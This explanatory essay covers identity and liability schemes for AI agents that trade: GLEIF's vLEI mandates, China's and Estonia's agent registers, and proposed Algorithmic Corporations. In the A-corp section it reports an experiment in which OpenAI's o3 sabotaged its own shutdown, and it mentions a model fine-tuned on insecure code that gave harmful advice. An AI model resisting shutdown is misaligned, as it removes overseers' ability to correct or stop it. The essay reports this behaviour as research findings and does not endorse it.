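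If the agent had asked for $600,000, the provider would have refused. It would also have refused if the finance chief had left on 10 March and the issuer had revoked her role, even if the company still wanted the conversion. Her successor would have had to issue a new mandate.

The chain proves she is the finance chief, but not that the company's rules let her approve $500,000 alone. Many companies require a second signature for large payments. GLEIF says the credentials need to support this, and its slides list signing by several people among the vLEI's features.

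The proposal is far from a finished standard. In one part of the paper, the mandate credential contains the agent's limits, while in another it serves as the agent's identity and a separate linked credential contains the limits. Nobody has defined the mandate credential's exact fields. Payment providers have no standard way to receive and check a chain of these credentials, and GLEIF acknowledges that the model cannot scale without a standard way to do this.

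### When both sides send agents

In the treasury example, only the provider checks a chain. In the valve order, each agent has to check the other's.

Suppose the manufacturer's head of purchasing has given the buying agent a mandate for valves, with a limit of €50,000 per order. The distributor's agent follows the chain to the manufacturer, finds the limit and rejects the order for 40,000 valves at €480,000. The distributor would be unwise to accept the order despite the limit, because it could hardly argue, having just read the limit, that the buying agent appeared to have permission to spend nearly ten times as much.

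The buying agent follows the other chain to confirm that the selling agent belongs to the distributor. Otherwise an impostor could quote a good price and disappear with the payment. The selling agent's mandate could also contain a minimum price, which Google's payment protocol has no place for. A retailer whose agent offered €900 laptops for €9 could then show that the buyer was able to see the €700 minimum.

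Showing the other side a spending limit can raise the price. The manufacturer wants 4,000 valves at €12 each, or €48,000. If the selling agent can read the buying agent's €50,000 limit, it can ask for €12.50 each and still get the order. GLEIF's paper mentions a cryptographic proof that a limit is high enough for a given payment, without revealing the limit. The distributor would learn that the agent may spend €48,000 but not how much more.

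GLEIF has not decided whether a purchasing agent that hands an order to a sourcing agent could issue that agent's mandate, or whether a person would have to issue both agents' mandates. Its planned pilot with supplier payments leaves out chains of several agents.

### What a mandate cannot know in advance

A credential issued on 1 March can state a limit of $500,000 per conversion that stays accurate all month. A monthly limit of $2 million is harder to enforce this way because each conversion reduces the amount left. If the treasury agent converted $1.5 million through one provider and $1.5 million through another, each provider would see an amount within the limit, but the agent would have exceeded it by $1 million.

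Cards avoid this problem because the issuing bank sees every purchase and checks the available funds each time. GLEIF points out that there may be no single intermediary with equivalent information about an agent's authority. Sanctions lists and the other party's status can also change after the mandate is issued.

GLEIF therefore separates the credential, which records who may do what, from a "policy engine", software that decides at the moment of payment whether a particular transaction may proceed. It considers five possible operators:

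- the buyer's bank
- the payment network
- an identity organisation such as GLEIF or a vLEI issuer
- a specialised payment company
- the buyer itself

Banks already check sanctions and answer to regulators, but they have been slow to build systems for agents. A large manufacturer could run its own engine and keep a single running total, while a small one probably could not. GLEIF leaves the choice open and says each candidate has commercial reasons to want the job.

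### What it costs to check

Every credential adds signatures and logs to check. GLEIF's paper estimates this added work if agents made about 28 million consumer purchases a day in the United States, such as taxi rides and groceries, with four credentials per purchase.

If the checker already has copies of the key histories and revocation logs, it can verify a chain in about a thousandth of a second. One server could then handle the day's purchases in about eight hours. If the checker had to fetch everything from the witnesses each time, verifying each chain would take several seconds, and the same purchases would need thousands of servers. GLEIF expects the actual number to be between tens and a few hundred.

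The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which a million research agents each make 10,000 tiny payments a day for data. That is 10 billion payments, about 350 times as many as in the consumer example, and GLEIF thinks checking could cost as much as the payments themselves, or more.

This seems too pessimistic for the payments agents make now. The blockchain network Base reported about 3.1 million agent payments through the stablecoin protocol x402 in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, averaging about 39 cents each. If a server costs $20 a day and a slow check occupies it for five seconds, the check costs about a tenth of a cent. For much of that time, the server would be waiting for witnesses to reply and could do other work. The cost would matter for payments of a fraction of a cent, but for most others the wait of several seconds would be a bigger nuisance than the cost.

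### An out-of-date copy

Checking a stored copy is quick, but the copy can miss a recent revocation. Suppose the distributor's agent updates its copies every 15 minutes, most recently at 10.00. At 10.02 the manufacturer's head of purchasing notices that the buying agent is behaving strangely and revokes its mandate. At 10.10 the agent orders €48,000 of valves, and the distributor's agent accepts because its copy still shows the mandate as valid.

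The manufacturer would say that it had withdrawn the agent's authority eight minutes earlier, while the distributor would say that the agent still appeared to have it. GLEIF's November 2025 slides say that checking a vLEI "instantly" shows whether it has been revoked. The working paper is more cautious and leaves three questions for further work: how old a copy may be, who should decide that, and who bears the loss in the meantime.

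The right interval depends on how easily the parties can undo a mistake. Fifteen minutes may be fine for valves that ship the next day, because the distributor can cancel the order before then, but it would be risky for an irreversible stablecoin payment. The companies could agree by contract, for example, that the distributor bears the loss if its copy was more than five minutes old. To apply such a rule, they would need a record of what the distributor's agent had checked and when. GLEIF proposes keeping one, but warns that it should not become a means of surveillance.

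A protocol also has to handle failures higher up the chain. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) proposes connecting a protocol for agents to the vLEI, and the security topics in its October version include a revoked credential, a compromised vLEI issuer and a period when GLEIF's records are unavailable. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it has no official standing.

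### The same key, but a different agent

The finance chief presumably tested the treasury agent before authorising it. If the AI company behind the agent's language model updates the model on 5 March, the agent may behave differently but will keep its key and mandate, so the provider would still see a valid chain.

GLEIF would keep the agent's identifier stable and record changes to its model or settings in additional signed statements. A cloud company could sign statements confirming which software was running on its machines, but it would first have to become a qualified vLEI issuer. GLEIF considers it more realistic for now that the agent's owner signs, using data from the cloud company. The distributor would then have to rely on the manufacturer's own statements about its agent. GLEIF says that even with such statements, proving that the software running at the moment of payment is the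 authorised version remains an open problem.

*Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) reports progress in research on recognising AI models as they change, but says these methods are not yet in production. Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, concludes that companies should put organisational credentials in place first.

Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to the working paper, instead treats the language model as untrusted and keeps the keys in separate, protected hardware. That hardware applies the limits and signs payments, so an update to the model could not raise the €50,000 limit.

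### Extending web logins instead

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to many websites with an account from a company such as Google or Microsoft. Most companies already have software that uses it. When a user signs in, the account provider gives the website a signed token that identifies the user. The paper would add a token that describes the agent and another in which the user grants the agent specific permissions for a limited time.

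The manufacturer's head of purchasing could set this up with her existing work account, without an LEI or a vLEI issuer. But the distributor would have to trust her account provider, and the account might show only that she has an address at the manufacturer's domain. The vLEI is designed to show which legal entity she represents and in what role. It may therefore be more useful between companies that haven't dealt with each other before, though the login method is more convenient for those that already work together.

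GLEIF adds that OpenID Connect can be cumbersome when an agent uses many services, since the user may have to sign in to each one. South and colleagues also discussed verifiable credentials, the broad family that includes the vLEI, as a way to depend less on a central provider. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, one of South's co-authors, took part in a GLEIF workshop in April 2026 and suggested the vLEI as a way to tie an agent's activity to a legal entity.

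### Nine issuers and no published count

GLEIF listed nine qualified vLEI issuers in October 2026. The first, Provenant, qualified in December 2022, and seven more followed in 2025. In November 2025 GLEIF said another 17 organisations were in its pipeline, but its list shows that only TrustAsia has joined since then. GLEIF does not appear to publish how many vLEIs exist, although it reports the number of LEIs every quarter. Each issuer sets its own fees.

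Companies have used vLEIs for other purposes. GLEIF signed its 2021 annual report with them. Provenant uses them to show people who answer a business call that it comes from the company it names. GLEIF's slides describe a digital trade platform where companies use them to sign shipping documents.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has tested the vLEI in Project Aperta, a prototype that connects countries' systems for sharing financial data. A small company that wants an account abroad usually has to prove its identity again. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports GLEIF's view that reusable credentials could reduce these repeated checks and speed up account opening and payments. These benefits would go to companies and the people who represent them, so the project is only indirect evidence about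 agents.

No company appears to have announced a live service in which agents use vLEIs to trade. The closest example is Agent-Anchor, a prototype that was runner-up in one category of a GLEIF hackathon in December 2025. It lets a customer talking to a company's voice or chat agent check that the agent really belongs to that company.

### GLEIF's interest, and its rivals

GLEIF is promoting its own system, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists making the vLEI the leading method for organisational credentials as one of the year's three objectives. Almost all of GLEIF's income, $18.6 million in 2025, came from fees that LEI issuers pay for each code, and it lost about $400,000. A company needs an LEI to get a vLEI, so wider use of vLEIs would probably increase this income. The working paper, which GLEIF says is not its official position, uses products from three contributors' companies, including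 Terminal 3, as examples. But it sets out the design's weaknesses in unusual detail for a document with so many interested contributors.

Kech's *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (2026) makes the strongest case for the vLEI over methods that identify only a device or an agent. A hardware key can prove that a certain agent is running on a certain machine, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

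An IETF draft that GLEIF discusses in its paper would instead give every agent its own identity and credentials, separate from its user's. GLEIF replies that an agent is a changing assembly of models, tools and data, so it is more practical to establish who controls it and what it may do. The two proposals overlap, because GLEIF's also gives each agent an identifier. The manufacturer would need that identifier to find out which of its thirty buying agents had ordered the valves.

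Among the vLEI's commercial rivals, the "know your agent" framework from Ant International, Visa and Mastercard has the advantage of the companies' existing customers. Forkast reports that it is meant to trace an agent's operator across their networks, set common certification requirements and monitor transactions continuously. If it works, a shop that accepts cards may see little reason to ask for a vLEI as well. The vLEI is more useful when a company sells on credit, as the distributor does, and no card network guarantees payment, because it would at least show the seller whom to pursue.

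Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, has a company number that covers about 580 million private companies, according to A-Team Insight, nearly 190 times the number of active LEIs. The number alone can be copied as easily as an LEI, but its coverage shows how many companies GLEIF has yet to reach. Kech told A-Team Insight that he does not expect the LEI to operate in isolation.

In Europe, the main alternative may be the business wallets that the EU is developing. Companies could use them to store verified documents about themselves and present these to authorities and other companies. In February 2026 WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe, proposed extending the wallets' rules to AI agents, so that an agent could act for a business and remain accountable to it. The consortium did not set out a technical design.

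The LEI is an optional part of the identity data that EU wallets hold for companies. If the manufacturer and the distributor were both in the EU, their agents might be able to identify them through the wallets without an LEI. GLEIF wants the wallets to accept several kinds of identifier and credential so that they also work with companies outside the EU. It also wants companies to be able to change an agent's powers without getting a new credential from an outside issuer each time. Otherwise, companies could hardly use the wallets for agents that work for only a few minutes.

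## National registration of agents: China and Estonia

The vLEI relies on private issuers to connect an agent to a company. China and Estonia want to use the state's own records of people and companies instead. In the Chinese system, a seller can check that a verified person or company is behind an agent without learning which one. Estonia plans to let people register a second official code for software that acts for them. Neither country currently plans to make registration compulsory.

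### How China links an agent to a verified owner

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese system. The system's architect and staff of three state bodies involved in it co-wrote the paper, so it is well informed but hardly neutral. It has no figures on use because, when it was written in July 2026, the operators were still testing the system internally and planned a public launch by the end of September.

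Suppose Chen, a freelance designer in Chengdu, wants her agent to order printing. She starts with an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends her to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks her identity, including her face. The ministry tells the center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her, such as R-83. Any other service would get a different number for Chen, so two services could not compare numbers to find out that they share a customer. The center then gives her a digital identifier without learning her name.

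Chen then installs the center's connector, a program that her agent uses to reach the identity system. Her agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The center registers the public key and issues a credential that links the key to her identifier. She can link more agents later without another face check. CNNIC, the body that runs China's .cn internet domain, also gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

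When the agent contacts a print shop that requires verification, it uses the credential to produce a fresh proof that it has a verified owner. The shop keeps the proof in case of a dispute. The agent can also sign the order, which would make it hard for Chen to deny that her agent had placed it. Nobody in the transaction sees her name:

| Who | What they know |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | R-83 is Chen, but not that she has an agent |
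| State Information Center | The agent belongs to R-83, but not who R-83 is |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and location on the network |
| Print shop | The agent's address, and that it has a verified owner |

For a company, the national register of organisations takes the ministry's place. He et al. say little about this route because company registrations are mostly public.

If an agent starts sub-agents that use the same connector, they inherit its link and keys. A manufacturer could run thirty buying agents this way after a single registration, but a distributor that received an order for 40,000 valves could not prove which of the thirty had sent it. Linking each agent separately would solve this. The link does not show what an agent may buy, so the distributor would still need a mandate stating the manufacturer's spending limit.

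### Who can recover the name

To identify Chen, a court or law-enforcement authority orders the center to hand over R-83, then orders the ministry to reveal who R-83 is. He and colleagues call this division "split-knowledge binding". A US regulator tracing a stock order also starts from a code, but it can get the customer's name from a single broker.

Splitting the link between two agencies protects against thieves and dishonest employees, since a break-in at either agency would reveal only half of it. It protects much less against the state, which can compel both agencies. No technical control blocks an improper request. The Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police, so a police investigator would need only one piece of information from outside the ministry.

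Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The system would not notify Chen that someone had identified her.

The agencies may act only on a "valid legal instrument", and which cases qualify matters to sellers. He and colleagues include breach of contract among the harms that tracing should address, but they also give the use of tracing in civil disputes as an example of how a power meant for serious crime might expand. So a print shop that Chen had not paid could not count on getting her name.

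Government agencies can also ask the center to block a person's agents without learning who the person is. The block takes effect the next time a shop checks one of the agents. It is not settled which agencies may ask for a block or how the person could appeal.

The agent system is an addition to the ministry's identity service, which has had its own regulations since July 2025. He and colleagues also propose an independent oversight body, regular reviews of the tracing power and published statistics on its use. None of these safeguards is part of the system yet.

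### What Estonia plans to register

Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code that identifies them to banks and in government databases. The code is not secret. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) calls it "an address, not a lock", because signing in also requires a passcode and either an ID card or a phone app. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and the essay gives his personal view of the plan.

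Estonians can already give one another limited powers online. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own identity, with permissions the company has granted her. If the company's AI agent did the same work using the owner's login, the tax office would think it was dealing with the owner. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, reports that the plan is meant to spare people from having to give a bot their entire digital identity.

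In June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for agents to act for people, companies and other organisations within set limits. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a certain amount.

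By August, the design under discussion would give each person a second code, probably beginning with 9, in a separate register. Ilves explains that the code would belong to the agents' owner, who could use it for many agents and replace them at will. Mandates attached to the code would record what the owner had allowed the agents to do, and the agents would not become legal persons.

The bill that followed was less ambitious. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the October draft would at first let only individuals register, with one agent each. The authorities could look up whom an agent was acting for. Other bodies had 12 days to respond to the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), published by the Russian-language Estonian business site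 Деловые ведомости. No ministry approved it by the deadline.

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as a person can with the national ID card. This is a serious objection, because without such proof a fraudster could copy an agent's registration code as easily as an LEI.

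Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the country's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, but parliament must still approve it. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* notes that the June announcement did not specify when the system would start or who would be liable for an agent's acts.

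### The case for making everyone register

A fraudster can choose not to join a voluntary register. Hadfield and Koh's first route to accountability would close this gap by requiring an identified person or company to register each agent and answer for what it does.

Alan Chan and co-authors made a related argument in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Aircraft have identifiers that let investigators find a particular plane and look up others of the same model. An identifier for a running AI system could likewise show an investigator whom to question, or a victim whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and co-authors thought identifiers were most justified for systems that could have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions. They concentrated on how companies and governments could encourage the use of identifiers, so their paper only partly supports a universal duty.

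He and colleagues add that monitoring, public ratings and preventive controls are useful but do not give an injured party anyone to sue. This is true, but a buyer who can get a card payment reversed may not need to sue, so the case for registration is stronger for sales on credit and for harm to bystanders.

The LEI's growth also supports compulsion, but its many lapsed codes suggest that a duty to register once would not keep the records current.

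### Objections to compulsory registration

A register of agents can be compatible with the law's reluctance to hold people liable for unforeseeable events, which Hadfield and Koh see as an obstacle. The police can use a car's number plate to find its owner, but the owner is not automatically to blame for a crash. A victim could likewise use the register to find out whom to sue, and a court would decide whether that person was at fault.

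A more practical problem is that the registered owner may be a front. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. In China, someone paid to pass the face check once could then link any number of agents. Tracing those agents would correctly identify their registered owner, but that person would have no assets and no knowledge of what the agents had done. Compulsory registration would probably increase demand for people willing to act as fronts.

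Registration also gives the state a new way to watch its citizens. In China, the center can see that several agents belong to R-83, and a single order to the ministry would link Chen's name to all their recorded activity. Businesses can also learn a lot, because an agent's address is the same everywhere and two shops could combine their records of it. The system would not give them a name, but the appointments an agent books for a family may soon reveal who the family is.

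A cryptographic system could require, for example, three of five separate bodies to cooperate before anyone could identify an owner. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their design, but object that it would mean rebuilding the national identity service and that the state would probably appoint all five bodies anyway. They leave open whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities enough to justify the existing design. Under their own framework, the design should not be used without that restraint.

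Estonia's data tracker suggests a partial reply. It shows people which state agencies have looked at their personal data, and the justice minister says it has helped uncover several cases of misuse. *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the tracker covers 22 databases and that a separate bill would extend it to about 300, including those of the police. If the tracker also covered the agent register, owners could discover improper searches. They would learn of a police investigation only after it had ended, but Chen has no right to be told at all.

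The Chinese design would be relatively easy for small operators. A plumber would need one identity check and then a short linking step for each agent. The burden grows if an agent starts dozens of short-lived copies. Letting the copies inherit one registration saves work but makes it impossible to tell them apart. Estonia's initial limit of one agent per person could be more awkward, for example if a plumber uses one agent to buy parts and another to do his taxes. A law could exempt agents that spend less than, say, €1,000 a month. This spending threshold would have to cover all of an owner's agents together, or people could avoid registration by using more agents.

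The hardest objection to national registration is that no country can register every agent its residents might deal with. Anyone can download a model and run it in a country that has no register. Estonia's e-Residency programme gives foreign entrepreneurs an Estonian digital identity, so honest foreigners might one day be able to register their agents from abroad, but fraudsters would have no reason to.

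### Refusing to deal with unregistered agents

A country could instead forbid businesses within its borders to deal with unregistered agents. The EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule did this for securities, and it worked partly because the investment firms that had to enforce it needed a licence. In the Chinese system, each online service decides whether to demand proof of a verified owner. He et al. expect the pressure to register to grow as more services demand this proof, even without a law.

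A refusal works only if the seller can recognise an agent, and dishonest owners could disguise theirs as human customers. Banks and card networks might detect some disguised agents from unusual payment patterns, but they would also block some humans by mistake.

The law would also need a sensible penalty for a sale that an unregistered agent made anyway. If the law voided the contract, the manufacturer could escape an order for 40,000 valves by revealing that its own agent was unregistered. US states' rules for companies from other states are a better model. A company that does business in a state without registering there generally cannot sue in that state's courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid and others can still sue it. Under a similar rule for agents, an owner who failed to register would be unable to sue over the contract until it did, while the other party could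 still sue the owner.

### A sale from Ningbo to Tartu

Suppose a valve maker in Ningbo, China, has linked its selling agent to the Chinese system, and Estonia's system is running as the October draft described. The agent sells 4,000 valves for €48,000 to the buying agent of an engineering company in Tartu, Estonia. The two agents exchange no company names.

| Who wants the name | Ningbo seller | Tartu buyer |
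|---|---|---|
| The other company | Sees only that the agent has a verified owner | Cannot get it from the register |
| Chinese court or police | Can order the State Information Center and the company register to reveal it | Needs Estonia's help |
| Estonian authorities | Need China's help | Cannot find a company, because only individuals can register |

If the buyer paid and no valves arrived, the buyer would have a signed record that a particular Chinese agent had made the sale. But an Estonian court could not order the Chinese agencies to reveal the agent's owner. The buyer would have to go to the Chinese authorities itself or ask Estonia to request their help. It might find the owner faster through the bank account that received the €48,000.

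If the seller shipped first and the buyer did not pay, the Estonian register would be even less useful, and the seller would probably learn more from the delivery address. An employee in Tartu, for example, might have used an agent registered under her own code. The authorities would then find her name, but someone would still have to show that she was buying for her employer.

He and colleagues say that countries have no agreement yet to recognise each other's agent identities. A Chinese service that accepted only agents with Chinese credentials would therefore reject the Tartu buyer, even if Estonia had registered it carefully. They also predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards. Markets for agents could then split between these two groups of countries.

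Recognition would let each company's software check the other country's credentials, but it would not by itself reveal the other company's name. A company selling on credit needs to know the buyer's name before it ships. For this sale, the two companies could identify themselves to each other by exchanging verifiable Legal Entity Identifiers (vLEIs), without a court order from either country.

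## Giving agents a company of their own: the Algorithmic Corporation proposal

Two companies that exchange vLEIs learn each other's names but not whether the other can pay. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes a new kind of company that would hold an agent's assets as well as identify its owner. Humans would own this "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. Anyone harmed by those systems could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets.

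### Thin and thick identity

"Thin" identity ties each action of an AI system to a human principal. The vLEI and China's agent credentials mostly serve this purpose. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did wrong. The paper's argument for thick identity, and for A-corps as the way to get it, runs as follows:

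1. Holding humans liable is not enough. An agent's owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch every decision, since the point of an agent is to avoid having to. When an employee commits a violent crime, the law can punish the employee and not just the employer.
2. AI agents pursue goals and change course when one approach becomes costly. Legal penalties could therefore influence them, whether or not they are conscious.
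3. A penalty must hit the right unit. If Anna always gets the blame for what her twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty.
4. Every goal takes resources, above all the computing power that agents run on. An AI system that controls a company's assets therefore has a reason to protect them.
5. Such a system will give real power only to other systems that share its goals. Companies whose AI managers choose badly will run out of money. The survivors will behave like single agents and avoid liability because it costs them assets.

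It is hard to say where one AI agent ends and another begins. The manufacturer's thirty buying agents might share one goal, so that deleting the copy that ordered 40,000 valves would hardly matter to the rest, or each might aim only to complete its own order. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. The paper presents this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may just have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.

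With an A-corp, a court would not need to decide which of the thirty copies was at fault. All thirty would act for one company, and the court would take the money from that company.

### What an A-corp could do, own and lose

The human owners would register the A-corp, disclose their ownership and receive a unique number for it. A sale of the company would take effect only once the registry recorded it. The owners would give an AI manager a private key that would let it spend the company's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits.

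The manager could issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might allow an agent only to compare prices, and another might allow valve orders up to €50,000. The registry would publish the company's keys and could also publish these limits, so a seller's software could check an order in a fraction of a second.

Any action with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own. The A-corp could not disown such an action as outside the agent's job, as an employer sometimes can with an employee's. An order over the published limit would fail the check, and an act without a key or token would not legally be the A-corp's. This rule is clear for contracts but works less well for fraud and accidents, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's network has no reason to use its key or token.

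The A-corp could own money, goods, computing power and permissions such as licences, and a court could seize these assets to pay its debts. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested. The authors favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but they would accept unlimited liability if it proved necessary.

The paper still predicts that too few people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check its credentials first, and two criminals doing business may both prefer to stay anonymous. The paper therefore argues that the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check for them. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

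The paper is unclear about how easily a seller could learn the owners' names. It proposes disclosing ownership and publicly recording changes of owner, but it also compares the system to a card payment, in which the merchant normally does not learn who the customer is.

### The valve order with an A-corp on each side

Suppose the manufacturer and the distributor each trade through an A-corp, and the manufacturer has put €60,000 into the one that buys its parts. A token with a €50,000 limit would block the €480,000 order, as a vLEI mandate would.

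Suppose the AI manager had mistakenly issued a token for €500,000. The order passes the check, the distributor's A-corp ships 40,000 valves on credit, and the buying A-corp owes €480,000 but has only €60,000. If the valves resell for €6 each, they bring in another €240,000, which leaves the distributor's side €180,000 short.

If the manufacturer had ordered in its own name, it would have owed the full €480,000, and the distributor could have sought payment from its factory and bank accounts. An A-corp could therefore make the buyer easier to identify but still leave the seller worse off. A careful distributor would ask the manufacturer to guarantee the order, as sellers often ask parent companies to do for small subsidiaries. The manufacturer would then be fully liable again, and the A-corp would have added mainly a spending limit and a record.

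If the selling agent had changed the quantity and the buyer had paid in full, the selling A-corp would owe €432,000 back. The buyer would not have to prove which of the seller's agents was at fault. But the distributor might already have taken the money out of its A-corp as a dividend, and the buyer would then have to pursue the distributor itself.

The A-corp would not resolve disputes about contractual mistake either. The majority's test in *Quoine* depends on what a human knew, and an A-corp might have no human who knew anything about the order.

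### Would an AI system respond to losing assets?

The Algorithmic Corporation proposal comes with a website where visitors can see language models change their choices as the expected legal penalties change. This is evidence that a model can weigh a penalty when somebody describes it, but weaker evidence that an agent making a purchase will consider what a lawsuit would cost its company.

Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which language models behaved much like the rational decision-makers of economics textbooks, but also work that questions whether their preferences are stable. In one example they mention, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure computer code also began to give advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring an assassin to deal with a troublesome spouse. The best model in one set of 2024 tests did only 33% better than guessing at economic reasoning in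 strategic situations, though models have improved so much since then that this score is little evidence about agents today. But even an agent that can calculate a loss may not have a lasting goal that the loss would frustrate.

The extra zero in the valve order was probably accidental. A penalty can't stop an agent from misreading a number, but it could give the AI manager a reason to add a check on order size. Fines on ordinary companies work in much the same way.

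The owner could also weaken the incentive. The paper concedes in a footnote that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might withdraw all the assets and close the company. It suggests that owners of successful A-corps might instead let their AI managers spend some of the assets on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. But few manufacturers would want purchasing software that has its own goals and spends money on them.

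Competition would drive careless A-corps out of business, but not those that cheat and never get caught. Each careless A-corp might still leave someone unpaid when it fails.

Critics may also worry that owning property would help a badly aligned AI system gain enough power to ignore the law. The paper argues that such systems would seek resources anyway, and that courts could at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owned. It adds that AI systems that profit from lawful trade have less to gain from breaking away from the legal system. Confiscation, however, would work only while courts could still enforce their orders.

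### The trouble with empty companies

Even an A-corp that responded perfectly to incentives might take bad risks if it had little to lose. Suppose a deal has an even chance of earning it €100,000 or causing €480,000 of losses to others. If the A-corp had to pay for all the harm, it would lose €190,000 on average and should refuse. If it had only €60,000 to lose, it would gain €20,000 on average and should accept. The A-corp would lose money on average only if it had more than €100,000 to lose.

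An owner could exploit this by creating a thousand A-corps with €100 each. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. In another footnote, the authors respond to the concern that owners would create too many A-corps. They argue that registering and funding each one would cost money, and that splitting a business into so many pieces would make it hard to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

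The AT&T comparison fits fraudsters poorly, because they do not need repeat customers. Having to fund each company would deter them only if the law set a minimum amount, and the paper does not propose one. According to the paper, traders in large deals would avoid A-corps that seem unable to cover a loss. That would protect a distributor that checks, but not a pedestrian.

A minimum capital of €100,000 would make the gamble above unattractive, but it would exclude a self-employed plumber whose agent buys €240 of valves. A company could also spend its capital the day after registering. Tying an A-corp's published spending limit to its current assets minus its debts might work better. The registry would then need up-to-date figures for every company, which is much harder than storing keys.

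Compulsory insurance would suit small buyers better. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a proposal to treat advanced AI as a limited-liability company that must carry insurance for its victims. Under the proposal, its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. If one order in 10,000 left a seller with €180,000 in uncovered losses, insurance would cost €18 an order plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent.

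But many A-corps might run on the same language model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent can make the same mistake at the same time. If a faulty update led 5,000 A-corps to place such an order in one afternoon, the claims would total €900 million. Insurers would have to limit how much they covered on any one model. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure the risk would discourage companies from using agents at all.

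The proposal relies more on "piercing the veil", a rule that lets a court make a company's owners pay its debts. Courts can do this if the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Under the proposal, courts would apply the rule aggressively to A-corps. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing, or who negligently created a harmful system, could also be liable directly. In the valve dispute, the manufacturer would reply that €60,000 was plenty for orders of €48,000 and that the distributor could have asked for a guarantee. All these claims also depend on finding the owners.

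### Hidden owners

Even with ordinary companies, it can be hard to identify the people behind them. Many US states let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners. Delaware, for example, requires only the company's name, its registered office and a registered agent, which is a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. The LEI system identifies parent companies but not the people behind those companies.

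Nobody knows what share of shell companies, which have no real business, hide their owners. Researchers working for the World Bank and the United Nations studied 213 large corruption cases and reported in 2011 that 150 involved at least one company or similar structure that concealed who owned assets. In a 2012 experiment, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to remain anonymous. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all.

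Congress tried to address this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. From January 2024, the Act required tens of millions of companies to report the people who owned or controlled them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. That left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the requirement, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

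A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, and FinCEN announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the change relieves "millions of law-abiding business owners" without compromising national security (Bramwell 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). Opponents of the reporting duty had also objected to its steep penalties and worried about data security, according to Thomson Reuters' *domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

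The duty placed a real burden on companies that were no doubt mostly honest, but a register is meant to identify the few that want to hide. The duty lasted only about 15 months for US companies, and litigation disrupted much of that time, so no one found out how well it could work.

Other countries have kept their registers. Anyone can search the UK register online. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that opening the registers to everyone violated owners' privacy, and access now generally depends on having a legitimate interest.

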